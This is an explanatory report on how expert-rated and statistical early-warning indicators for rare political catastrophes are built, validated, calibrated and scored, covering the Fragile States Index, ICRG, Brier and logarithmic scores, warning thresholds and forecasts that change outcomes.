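# Expert-rated early-warning indicators for rare catastrophes: validity, calibration and use at AI developers

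## What expert-rated warning indicators are and what makes one valid

Expert-rated warning indicators are conditions that specialists score by judgement because they expect those conditions to affect the chance of a rare and severe event, such as the collapse of a state, a civil war or a mass killing. An expert rating is the score one specialist gives one case on one indicator. Donor governments use these ratings to help allocate aid, banks and multinational companies use them to judge their exposure to a country, and non-profit groups publish them as warnings. Several organisations now grade AI developers in much the same way. The main alternative is a statistical early-warning model, which is a formula fitted to past cases that turns measured indicators into a risk score or a probability. Users of either method need to know whether scores given now are related to what happens later.

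### How a panel's judgements become an index

The Conflict Assessment System Tool (CAST) is a widely used instrument from the Fund for Peace, a Washington non-profit concerned with weak and failing states. The *Conflict Assessment Framework Manual* (2014) sets out its twelve indicators and describes every score for each, from 0 (most stable) to 10.

Suppose a panel applies the manual to an imaginary country. Its politicians quarrel constantly but have managed a few coalitions, which fits the description for 7 on "Factionalized Elites". An armed group runs some districts without much violence, which fits 7 on "Security Apparatus". The economy has been weak for years without falling sharply, which fits 8 on "Economic Decline". If the other nine indicators average 7, the total is 85 out of 120. The Fund for Peace also publishes a yearly Fragile States Index under the same twelve headings, though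 it warns that the manual's scoring may differ from the index's. On the bands in the Fund's *What do the colors and categories in the index*, 85 falls under "Warning", five points below "Alert".

That number depends on judgements made well before anyone looked at the country, starting with the choice of indicators. Fabra Mata and Ziaja (2009), in *Users' Guide on Measuring Fragility*, compared eleven indices of state fragility and found that they used anywhere from two to 83 indicators. An indicator can also include the event it is meant to predict. CAST's description for 10 on "Group Grievance" includes ethnic cleansing, and its description for 8 on "State Legitimacy" includes violent regional opposition, so a country already at war scores high because of the war. That is reasonable for describing present conditions, but it doesn't help anticipate an onset, which is the start of a new event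 rather than the continuation of an old one. To anticipate an onset, the panel needs leading indicators, which are conditions it can observe beforehand.

Raters then need evidence. The manual offers a list of questions for each indicator and lets raters add their own. For the published index, the Fund for Peace runs search phrases over 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year, adds public statistics, and has a separate team review each of 178 countries. Choosing the search phrases and sources takes judgement. Official statistics do not remove the need for it because, as Fabra Mata and Ziaja point out, a government may report worse figures to qualify for aid or better ones for prestige. Finally, a panel checks that the scores look proportionate across countries, so the researchers' expectations can influence the scores.

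The rating scale builds in causal assumptions. On "Economic Decline", a strong economy in sharp decline with high inflation gets 7, while a weak economy that has stayed weak for a long time gets 8. Whether long stagnation endangers a state more than a sudden slump is an open question, but the scale's designers answered it in advance for every rater. Raters can also interpret the written descriptions differently. Fabra Mata and Ziaja discuss a question from another index, on whether the state's monopoly of force covers its whole territory. They suggest that if rebels with little public support held five percent of a country and three medium-sized cities, ten experts might give scores anywhere from 4 to 7. The Fund tries to narrow such differences with reference cases, such as a 10 for Somalia's absent public services and a 1 or 2 for Sweden's extensive ones.

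An index's designers must also decide how to weight its indicators. The Fragile States Index weights all twelve equally, which is itself a choice. The International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a commercial index in which more points mean less risk, uses unequal weights. The PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* allots up to 12 of 100 political points to internal conflict, 6 to corruption and 4 to the quality of the bureaucracy. In the panel run by the finance magazine Euromoney, individual experts can change the weights.

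Both the Fund and the PRS Group then add up the scores, so a good score on one component can offset a disastrous one on another. Under the ICRG weights, a country in open civil war that scored zero for internal conflict and full marks on everything else would total 88 and count as "Very Low Risk". No real country looks like that, but smaller offsets occur in every total. A designer who thinks that no state is stable without basic security could instead multiply by the security score, so that a zero there makes the whole index zero. Fabra Mata and Ziaja found that none of the eleven indices treated any function of the state as indispensable in this way.

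The last step is setting the warning threshold. When *Foreign Policy* magazine presented the Fund's index in 2007 and 2008, it labelled the twenty worst-placed countries "critical" whatever their scores. As a result, Timor-Leste was "critical" with 94.9 points in 2007, while Yemen was only "in danger" with 95.4 in 2008. The present bands have fixed limits, so the same score always gets the same label, but the Fund itself calls them "a vague guide". If a second panel scored the imaginary country one point higher on each indicator, its total would be 97 instead of 85, and the country would move from "Warning" to "Alert" with no change in the facts.

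### Ratings, rankings, forecasts and alerts

The 85 is a rating of present conditions. The Fund describes its indicators as "a snapshot in time" and cautions that the ratings "do not necessarily forecast when states may experience violence or collapse". Readers often misread such a number, partly because the same organisation may publish several products side by side.

| Product | What it claims | Example | What would count against it |
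|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of present conditions | How a case stands now on a given scale | 7 out of 10 on "Security Apparatus" | Facts that fit another description better |
| Ranking by risk | One case is more at risk than another | A list of countries from most to least likely to see a mass killing | Events that fall mostly on low-ranked cases |
| Probability forecast | The chance that a defined event occurs by a date | A 10% chance that a mass killing begins before 1 January 2015 | Over many forecasts, event rates that differ from the stated chances |
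| Alert level | The case has crossed a line at which somebody should act | "Alert" at 90 points or more | More missed events or false alarms than the user can accept |

A ranking can be useful even when every probability in it is low. Beieler's *Complementary Approaches to Forecasting Political Events* describes the Early Warning Project, a system for forecasting mass killings. Its statistical model ranked Myanmar highest, with no more than a 15 percent chance of a new state-led mass killing. The model would have flagged no country at the 50 percent threshold that many statistical programs use to count an event as "predicted", but analysts could still use the ranking to decide where to look. The project also ran a pool of experts who gave probabilities for onsets before a fixed date, which can be checked against what happened in a way that a rank cannot.

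Setting an alert level also requires weighing missed crises against wasted responses. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone, 2008) describes how an analyst sets a cutoff on a scale of risk scores and places every country above it in an "at-risk" group. A lower cutoff catches more of the coming crises but also flags more countries that stay calm. Where to set it depends on how bad each error would be for the user, which country expertise alone does not settle.

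An indicator's calibration can be checked only if its ratings are tied to probabilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so the event should occur in about one in ten of the cases given a 10 percent chance. If a hundred countries score 7 out of 10 and three of them collapse within a year, nobody can tell whether the 7 was too high, too low or exactly right, because the score doesn't correspond to any expected rate of collapse. The same is true of the ICRG's "High Risk" label, which means a political score between 50 and 59.9. The PRS Group supplies one-year and five-year assessments with best and worst cases, but it attaches no probability to the label.

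To make a rating checkable, its producer has to state a probability, define the event and set a time window. "High risk of conflict" might become a 3 percent chance that a conflict with at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year begins within twelve months. If the definition required 1,000 deaths, the event would be rarer and 3 percent would probably be too high. If the window were five years, a constant risk of 3 percent a year would add up to about 14 percent. An analyst could also count how often past scores of 7 preceded the event and use that frequency as the probability for new scores of 7. That would turn the rating into a forecast, which could be tested on later cases with a standard scoring formula.

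### Six properties that can come apart

"Valid" has several meanings in this field, and a rating may pass on one while failing on another.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. For expert panels, the relevant form is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different raters give the same case the same score. Raters can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. For example, some analysts use tax revenue as a share of GDP as a proxy for state strength, and raters who read the same figure would agree perfectly. But Fabra Mata and Ziaja report that Iraq, Angola and Equatorial Guinea, all rich in natural resources, collect about 35 percent of GDP, close to the 36.2 percent average of the OECD's mostly wealthy members. Raters using this proxy would therefore agree that Iraq's state was about as strong as a typical OECD state.

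The tax figure lacks content validity, the degree to which an indicator covers the concept it stands for. The question about the monopoly of force, by contrast, has good content validity because it covers the core of what a state is, but experts' answers may spread over four points of the scale.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. In Fabra Mata and Ziaja's comparison, correlations between fragility indices were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. They suggest that the indices may all be accurate or may all use much the same data, and the correlations alone don't show which explanation is right. Measures can also agree about levels but disagree about change. *Political Risk, Economic Risk and Financial Risk* (Erb, Harvey and Viskanta, 1996) compared a survey in which bankers rated countries with the ratings of the credit agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's,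 and the two orderings of countries correlated at 0.95 in October 1995. The agencies' orderings also correlated at 0.90 with the ICRG's financial rating. But when Erb and colleagues correlated half-yearly ratings within each country and averaged the results across countries, the correlation between the bankers' survey and the same ICRG rating was only 0.26. This low correlation is more troubling for early warning, which depends on detecting when a country gets worse.

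Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating given now is related to later events. Convergence between measures does not establish it. In *Vulnerability to Intrastate Conflict*, Hughes, Moyer and Sisk (2011) examined six prominent measures of vulnerability to conflict and found that four of them routinely scored countries alike. They also noted that many of the measures had not rated Libya as particularly vulnerable before its 2011 war, and that nobody had systematically compared the measures with actual outbreaks of violence. One missed country proves little about an index. The lack of a systematic comparison is a larger problem because it left the predictive validity of these well-known measures unknown, even where they agreed. An indicator can also help predict events despite having low content validity. Infant mortality, for example, is a poor description of political instability,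 but a leading statistical model uses it as one of its inputs to predict instability.

Discrimination and calibration are different aspects of predictive performance, as an invented example shows. Suppose that three of 160 countries will have an onset this year. One forecaster gives ten countries a 60 percent chance and the other 150 a 20 percent chance, and all three onsets occur among the ten. Discrimination, which is how well scores separate cases that go on to have the event from those that do not, is excellent. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn case with the event was scored riskier than a randomly drawn case without it. The AUC here is 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But calibration is very poor, because the stated probabilities implied 36 onsets, twelve times the real number. A second forecaster gives every country a 2 percent chance, roughly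 the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among comparable cases in a given period. This correctly implies about three onsets but does not help identify where they will happen. Plain accuracy hides both faults. Beieler notes that a model that always predicts no new mass killing is right about 98 percent of the time.

### Where the methods came from, and what they share

For most of the period after the Second World War, policymakers and intelligence agencies relied on the qualitative judgement of specialists in particular countries. According to Goldstone, they later turned to formal methods because those specialists had failed to predict major events. Commercial publishers were early to express such judgement in numbers. The editors of *International Reports*, a newsletter on international finance, created the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) in 1980 for clients with business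 abroad. Bankers rated countries from 0 to 100 for the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which gave more weight to respondents with wider international exposure.

The statistical alternative dates from 1994, when the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force at the request of Vice President Al Gore, according to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*. The task force, which later became the Political Instability Task Force, searched country data from 1955 onward for conditions that preceded crises. Around the same time, the political scientist Pauline Baker designed CAST with the US Army Peacekeeping Institute, and she first presented it in 1996, according to The Fund for Peace.

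Both traditions use expert judgement and statistics. The Task Force model that Goldstone describes has four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, state-led discrimination and the number of neighbouring countries in conflict. Regime type comes from Polity, a dataset in which experts code each country's institutions. The most powerful signal in the model is a partial democracy with factional politics, and a person has to decide whether a country's politics are factional, much as CAST's raters do under "Factionalized Elites". Task Force specialists also judged whether each country had been stable or in crisis in each year, which is the outcome the model predicts. The Fund for Peace, in turn, feeds public statistics into its expert index. A model differs from a panel mainly in combining its evidence with a fitted formula rather than by judgement or preset points.

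Goldstone argues that if two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, both will be wrong in only 4 percent of cases. But a miscoded regime can mislead a model and an expert panel at once, so their agreement can be weaker confirmation than that figure suggests. He also describes a forecast that depended on one such code. The model forecast stability for Thailand under Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra, relying on annual data that classed the country as a full democracy in 2005. That label no longer fitted after parties boycotted the April 2006 election, and the army took power that September.

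## How ratings of rare events can be scored

An analyst scores ratings by comparing them with what happened afterwards, over many cases and using a rule chosen in advance. The choice of rule matters a great deal when the event is rare, because some popular rules favour a forecaster who never warns of anything, and others give the same score to a sensible probability and to one ten times too high.

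Suppose a panel rates 1,000 cases, each covering one country in one year. It rates 200 cases high and 800 low. The event then begins in ten cases, seven rated high and three rated low. That is a base rate of 1 percent, about the rate at which countries see a new mass killing in a given year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*. The figures below for this hypothetical panel are calculated from these counts.

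### Accuracy, precision and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases that a yes-or-no prediction gets right. If an analyst reads the high grade as "yes" and the low grade as "no", the panel is right about seven events and 797 quiet cases, or 80.4 percent. Always saying "no" does better, at 99 percent, because accuracy counts a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad, and the panel's false alarms far outnumber the catastrophes it could miss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out this hidden assumption formally in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

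Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event then occurs:

precision = flagged cases with the event ÷ all flagged cases = 7 ÷ 200 = 3.5%

So 193 of the panel's 200 warnings are false alarms, in large part because the event is rare. The panel gives its high grade to 70 percent of cases where the event occurs and 19.5 percent of cases where it doesn't. With the same rates and an event that struck one case in ten, its precision would be about 29 percent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, reports that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70 percent when half the people have the outcome, 25 percent when a tenth do, and 10 percent when 3 percent do. An official with a list of warnings needs to know its precision, but precision is a poor way to compare two panels that forecast events of different rarity.

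AUC, which pairs each case that had the event with each case that did not, avoids that problem. Ties count as half:

AUC = share of pairs in which the event case has the higher grade + ½ × share of ties

Pairing each of the panel's ten events with each of the 990 quiet cases gives 9,900 pairs. The event case has the higher grade in 5,579 pairs and the same grade in 3,742. Counting each tie as half gives (5,579 + 1,871) ÷ 9,900, or about 0.75.

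AUC measures only how well forecasts rank cases. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that AUC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the forecasts. The panel's 193 false alarms are also hard to infer from its AUC of 0.75.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use when events are rare. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of events caught as the cutoff changes. Using a model that predicts war as its example, the paper argues that AUC counts recognising quiet cases as much as recognising wars. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the precision-recall area is not generally better for rare events and can unduly favour improvements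 in groups where the event is already common. For a country index, better sorting of risk within a violent region could raise the score more than better detection of danger in a calm one. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by reporting the AUC together with the precision and the share of events caught at the cutoff that users will apply.

### Scores for stated probabilities

None of these measures checks whether a probability is the right size. For that, an analyst needs a scoring rule that takes the probability itself. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

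Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. If a panel states p for every case in a grade, and the event occurs in a fraction q of them, the average score in that grade is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the algebra. The expression simplifies to p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes that the risk is q therefore expects the lowest score from stating q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

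Averaging over all grades then splits the whole score into three parts. Here w is the share of cases in a grade and b is the overall base rate:

Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The sum of w(p − q)² measures miscalibration, and it is zero if every stated probability matches the observed frequency. Forecasters often call this term "reliability", but it is unrelated to agreement between raters. The sum of w(q − b)² is resolution, the degree to which the grades separate cases with different event rates. Higher resolution lowers the score, which is better. The final term, b(1 − b), is uncertainty, the score of somebody who states the base rate for every case. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper rules in general, meaning those that only an honest forecast can optimise, allow a split of this kind.

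With a base rate of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Suppose the panel grades 20 percent of cases high and 80 percent low, and states the observed frequency for each grade, 3.5 percent for high and 0.375 percent for low. Its miscalibration is then zero, and its resolution is 0.2 × 0.025² + 0.8 × 0.00625², or about 0.00016. The resulting Brier score is 0.00974, only about 1.6 percent better than the score for always stating the base rate, although the event was more than nine times as likely in high-grade cases as in low-grade ones. The improvement is small because even a good warning raises the probability only from 1 percent to 3.5 percent, and squaring this small difference makes it smaller.

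If the panel multiplied both probabilities by ten, to 35 percent and 3.75 percent, the order of the cases and the AUC would stay the same. But the miscalibration term would rise from zero to 0.0208, and the Brier score would rise to 0.0305, about three times as high (worse) as the score from stating the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a simple test of whether forecasts are useful, which is whether resolution exceeds miscalibration. These ratings would fail it, because their miscalibration is about 130 times their resolution.

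The logarithmic score is the other widely used proper rule:

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

If the event occurs, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 10 percent by 2.3 points, one of 1 percent by 4.6 and one of 0.1 percent by 6.9. The penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

| What the panel states (high / low) | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
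|---|---|---|---|
| Never: 0% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.0100 | Infinite |
| Base rate: 1% / 1% | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Observed frequencies: 3.5% / 0.375% | 0.75 | 0.0097 | 0.050 |
| Ten times too high: 35% / 3.75% | 0.75 | 0.0305 | 0.131 |
| Ten times too low: 0.35% / 0.0375% | 0.75 | 0.0100 | 0.064 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how heavily they penalise understated risks. If the panel understates every risk tenfold, its Brier score is only about 2 percent worse than if it had stated the observed frequencies, and even answering "never" every time scores about as well as the base rate. The same understatement makes its logarithmic score 28 percent worse. The logarithmic score also rewards the panel's real knowledge more, with an improvement over the base rate of about 10.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent on the Brier score. An organisation that worries mainly about missed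 catastrophes has reason to consider the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score's severity is also a weakness, because a single forecast of zero probability for an outcome that then occurs can ruin an otherwise decent record. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But the Korean forecasts had an infinite logarithmic score because they included such a mistake. The Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat this as "an unforgivable sin", but it is arguably about the worst mistake a forecaster of catastrophes can make.

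Neither rule rewards honest forecasts unless it is also applied to cases where no disaster occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how the public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which makes "always predicting calamity" a sensible strategy. If an inquiry looked only at the ten events in the example, the panel's calibrated forecasts would get a Brier score of 0.95, much worse than the 0.57 for the tenfold exaggerations. Predicting certain disaster in every case would get a perfect score of zero. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because nobody checks false alarms.

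*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examines warning signs of ecological collapse, such as growing swings in a population. Earlier work had mostly tested these signs on systems already known to be approaching collapse, and so had largely overlooked false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings fitted one model of a stable system and one of a deteriorating system, simulated 500 series from each, and counted how often a given sign would raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. Error rates for common signs were sometimes severe, even under favourable assumptions.

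### From grades to probabilities

Most expert ratings are grades or points, so an analyst has to convert them to probabilities before using a Brier or logarithmic score. The simplest conversion uses observed frequencies, such as the panel's 3.5 and 0.375 percent.

Raw frequencies may not follow the order of the grades. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) discusses an invented loan book with 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C. In one year nobody in A defaults, two borrowers in B do and one in C does. The observed default rates are 0, 0.5 and 0.33 percent, so C looks safer than B. Monotone regression corrects this by pooling neighbouring grades whenever the safer one has the higher rate. Grades B and C together have three defaults among 700 borrowers, so both would get 0.43 percent. Dimitriadis and colleagues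 favour this method because it chooses the groups automatically, whereas an analyst who sets them by hand can influence the result. The drawback is that the method no longer distinguishes between pooled grades, such as B and C here.

Logistic regression uses a smooth curve instead:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × score

The analyst chooses a and b to fit past outcomes, assuming that each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor, whether the move is from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9. With that assumption, estimates for scores with few events can draw on data from the rest of the scale. Estimates at the top of the scale depend mostly on the assumption, and there may be hardly any past cases there to check it against.

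All these methods need events, and the analyst has few of them. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.1 percent for the panel's high grade and from about 0.1 to 1.1 percent for the low grade. If two of the seven high-grade events had happened in low-grade cases instead, the frequencies would have been 2.5 and 0.625 percent, and the high grade would have carried four times the risk of the low grade instead of nine. If the panel had stated probabilities of 3.5 and 0.375 percent in advance, its improvement over the base rate would then have been 0.3 percent instead of 1.6 percent. For this reason, an analyst should estimate the probabilities on one set of cases and score them on another. The observed frequencies are also perfectly calibrated by construction on the original 1,000 cases.

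Adding indicators makes the problem worse. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes how logistic regression on small samples of rare events tends to underestimate their probability on average. It cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events for each variable in the formula, or up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to choose the variables, though later research suggests that sample size and the share of events matter too. By that rule, the panel's ten events are barely enough for one variable. Fitting separate weights for the twelve CAST indicators would require 120 to 240 events, which would take 75 to 150 years to collect with 160 countries and a base rate of 1 percent a year.

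*Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) compared methods for predicting banking crises, using data on 15 crises in 15 European economies over nearly four decades. Holopainen and Sarlin noted that a country's estimated crisis probability may cross a warning threshold through sampling error alone, and that nobody had tested for this. They repeatedly resampled the data and refitted their models to see how much each probability and threshold varied. Several of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, but averages of several models did significantly better than single models.

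### What a record without events can show

The worst catastrophes may never have happened before. An observed frequency of zero limits how high the risk could plausibly be, but it doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

If each of n independent trials carries a risk p, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

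(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n.

Pluto and Tasche use the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 0.99 percent for 300 borrowers without a default, compared with 1 percent from the shortcut. For only 20 trials, the exact bound is 13.9 percent and the shortcut gives 15 percent. The bound is the largest risk that is reasonably consistent with the record, and the true risk may be far lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without an event, or almost 19 years of observations for a group of 160 countries.

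Even that assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true of countries or companies. A good year for the world economy helps many borrowers at once, so 300 borrowers staying solvent in one good year provide less information than 300 independent trials. Pluto and Tasche allowed for this by using the minimum correlation in the international bank-capital rules of the time, which raised the bound for the 300 borrowers from 0.99 to 2.78 percent. Observing the same borrowers for five years without a default lowered it to 0.37 percent, because conditions change from year to year. If the trials had been independent, five years would have lowered it to about 0.2 percent.

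Pluto and Tasche also found a way to tighten the upper bound on the default rate of the safest grade. Considered alone, 100 grade A borrowers without a default give an upper bound of almost 3 percent. But if grade A is at most as risky as grades B and C, and none of the 800 borrowers in the whole portfolio has defaulted, the bound for A is 0.37 percent. This lower figure depends on the assumption that the grades are in the right order. A bank may have other evidence for that order, but it remains unproven for an expert panel with no events on record.

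### Setting the threshold

Suppose acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L. Acting is worthwhile if the expected loss, p × L, exceeds C:

act if p > C ÷ L

Flores and colleagues derive the same rule for calibrated forecasts. A threshold of 1 percent therefore implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 99 rather than 100 because acting in time would also have had a downside. Accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent, which none of the panel's cases comes near.

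Suppose a preventive mission costs one unit and always prevents an event that would otherwise cost 100. Without any missions, the ten events cost 1,000 units. Sending a mission to every country also costs 1,000. Sending missions only to the 200 high-grade countries costs 200, plus 300 for the three events they miss. The panel's rating therefore halves the total cost, although it improved the Brier score by only 1.6 percent.

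The figures differ so much because the Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 100 percent equally, including many that no sensible official would use, such as a 60 percent chance of mass killing before sending a diplomat. The logarithmic score puts more weight on very low and very high thresholds, which is why the panel did better on it. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the avoidable loss over a plausible range of thresholds. They tried this on predictions of breast cancer, where experts disagree about whether preventive treatment should start at a risk of 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. Of the four models they compared, one adjusted to work well near 2 percent had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), but the best score for thresholds between 1.66 and 3 percent. For the two-grade panel, restricting the thresholds to between 0.5 and 3 percent raises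 the improvement over the base rate from 1.6 to about 32 percent. An evaluator should fix the range before seeing the results, because the choice can reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

Whether a rating helps also depends on who uses it. The two grades change a decision only if the user's threshold lies between 0.375 and 3.5 percent, meaning a loss between about 29 and 267 times the cost of acting. A user with more at stake would act on both grades, and one with less at stake would act on neither. Calibration also matters. If the panel exaggerated tenfold and a government with a 1 percent threshold believed it, both grades would call for a mission and the government would again pay for 1,000 missions. But a ministry that can afford exactly 200 missions needs only the ranking, which the exaggeration doesn't change.

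Some measures build in a trade-off between missed events and false alarms instead of letting the user choose it. The F1 score, for example, combines precision with the share of events caught. According to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the implicit trade-off in F1 and several similar measures shifts with the base rate, so thresholds chosen with them become unstable as events get rarer. This is a flaw, because how acceptable it is to miss a massacre should not depend on how common massacres are.

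### Warnings that prevent the event

The scoring methods so far assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes, but warnings are meant to prevent events, and the more they prevent, the worse the panel scores. Suppose governments respond to the panel's high grades and prevent five of the seven events. The high grade now has two events in 200 cases, or 1 percent, so the panel's 3.5 percent looks far too high. Its AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.60, and its Brier score is worse than if it had given every case the new base rate of 0.5 percent. If governments prevented all seven events, the AUC would fall to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

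Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the risk. For example, a government might act whenever the stated risk is above 2 percent, and its action might cut the risk from 3.5 to 1 percent. If the panel says 3.5 percent, the government acts and the true risk falls to 1 percent, but if the panel says 1 percent, the government does nothing and the true risk stays at 3.5 percent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses the same problem with a forecast of Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing.

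*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate events. A forecaster expects the best Brier score when the outcome is close to certain, and so gains from any prediction that makes the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that for yes-or-no events, suitable rules can keep the answer with the best expected score close to an honest one if the forecaster's influence on the event is limited. In the paper's simulations of a simple setting, however, errors were often larger than five to ten percent. An error of that size in a probability would be larger than a forecast of 3.5 percent.

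One remedy is to make the forecasts conditional. The panel would put the risk at 3.5 percent if nobody acts and 1 percent if the government sends a mission, and both estimates could be true. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. It would fail if publishing the forecast also frightened off investors or encouraged rebels, unless the conditions covered those reactions too.

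A conditional forecast is harder to score than to make, because only one of the two conditions occurs. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher stated chance. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. By claiming that the better action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the forecaster can steer the decision-maker to the worse one, whose results are more predictable, and expect a better score of 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the better action.

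*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways around this. One is to have several forecasters compete in a contest in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. The other is for the decision-maker to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being chosen. Cases that received an unlikely action then count for more in the score, which requires knowing how likely each action was. For mass killing, random choice would mean deliberately leaving some countries in danger without help. Even if governments did this for 20 of the 200 high-grade countries, and each had a 3.5 percent risk, there would be no event about half the time, and the evaluators would learn very little. The research on forecasts that change outcomes is also largely mathematical. Boeken and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, and the results of Chan and of Oesterheld and colleagues come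 from proofs and numerical models.

A more practical step is to record every intervention, with its date and scale, so that evaluators can separate cases with an intervention from those without. But governments don't choose at random where to intervene. Suppose the 200 high-grade countries include 100 with a risk of 6 percent and 100 with a risk of 1 percent, and that governments recognise the more dangerous group and halve its risk. Evaluators will then see three events per hundred countries with an intervention and one per hundred without, so intervention will appear to triple the risk when it actually halved it. Evaluators need a log of interventions to correct for prevention, but they also need to know what governments knew when they chose where to act.

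Forecasters can also shorten the time window, which leaves people less time to respond and change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who limited their forecasts to periods in which new public health measures were unlikely to matter. But shorter windows contain fewer events. A yearly risk of 1 percent, for example, is less than 0.1 percent a month. A warning that comes too late to affect the outcome is also of little use for preventing it.

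Scoring near misses, such as failed coup attempts, along with catastrophes would help with both prevention and rarity. If there were nine near misses for every catastrophe, the panel would have 100 events to learn from instead of ten. The count would also include catastrophes prevented late, as when the police break up a plot, though not those prevented early, as when a political settlement means that nobody plots in the first place. Near misses may also have different causes from full catastrophes, so a panel could predict one well and the other badly. The count also depends on how well each country detects and reports near misses. A country with a free press and competent police may report many foiled plots while a more dangerous one reports none, which would lower the score of a panel that had ranked the two correctly.

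## The track record of statistical early-warning models

The best-documented statistical models rank countries by risk much better than chance, but most of the countries they flag remain stable. Most published accuracy figures come from backtests, which test a method on past events. A live forecast, published before the outcome, is a harder test because researchers who choose the variables for a backtest usually know which countries later became unstable.

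### The Political Instability Task Force model

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues looked for conditions that preceded political instability between 1955 and 2003. They counted a civil war as instability if fighting that involved the state killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. They also counted "adverse regime changes", which were collapses of central authority, radical revolutions or sharp turns away from democracy, such as a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity's 21-point scale. They included genocide and politicide (the sustained killing of political opponents), but excluded peaceful transitions to democracy and negotiated break-ups such as Czechoslovakia's.

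Because these events often overlap, the researchers merged those that occurred in the same country less than five years apart. This left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9 percent. They had reliable data from two years before the onset for 117 of these episodes.

They then borrowed a design that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. For each onset, they randomly chose three countries from the same region that were stable at the time. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa had an onset in 1969, for example, they chose three others in the region that had no instability from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four on data from 1967. Without this matching, a formula could have scored well just by separating Africa from Europe. The two-year gap between data and onset is the model's lead time, although an analyst working in real time would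 lose some of it waiting for the year's statistics.

The researchers tested many variables and kept four. The odds of an onset were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with factional politics as in a full autocracy. They were 22 times as high in countries with armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states, and nearly seven times as high in a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality as in one at the 25th. They were roughly twice as high in countries with state-led discrimination against a minority. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for neighbouring conflicts runs from 3.4 to 142, because only 11 onsets occurred in countries with conflict in that many neighbouring states.

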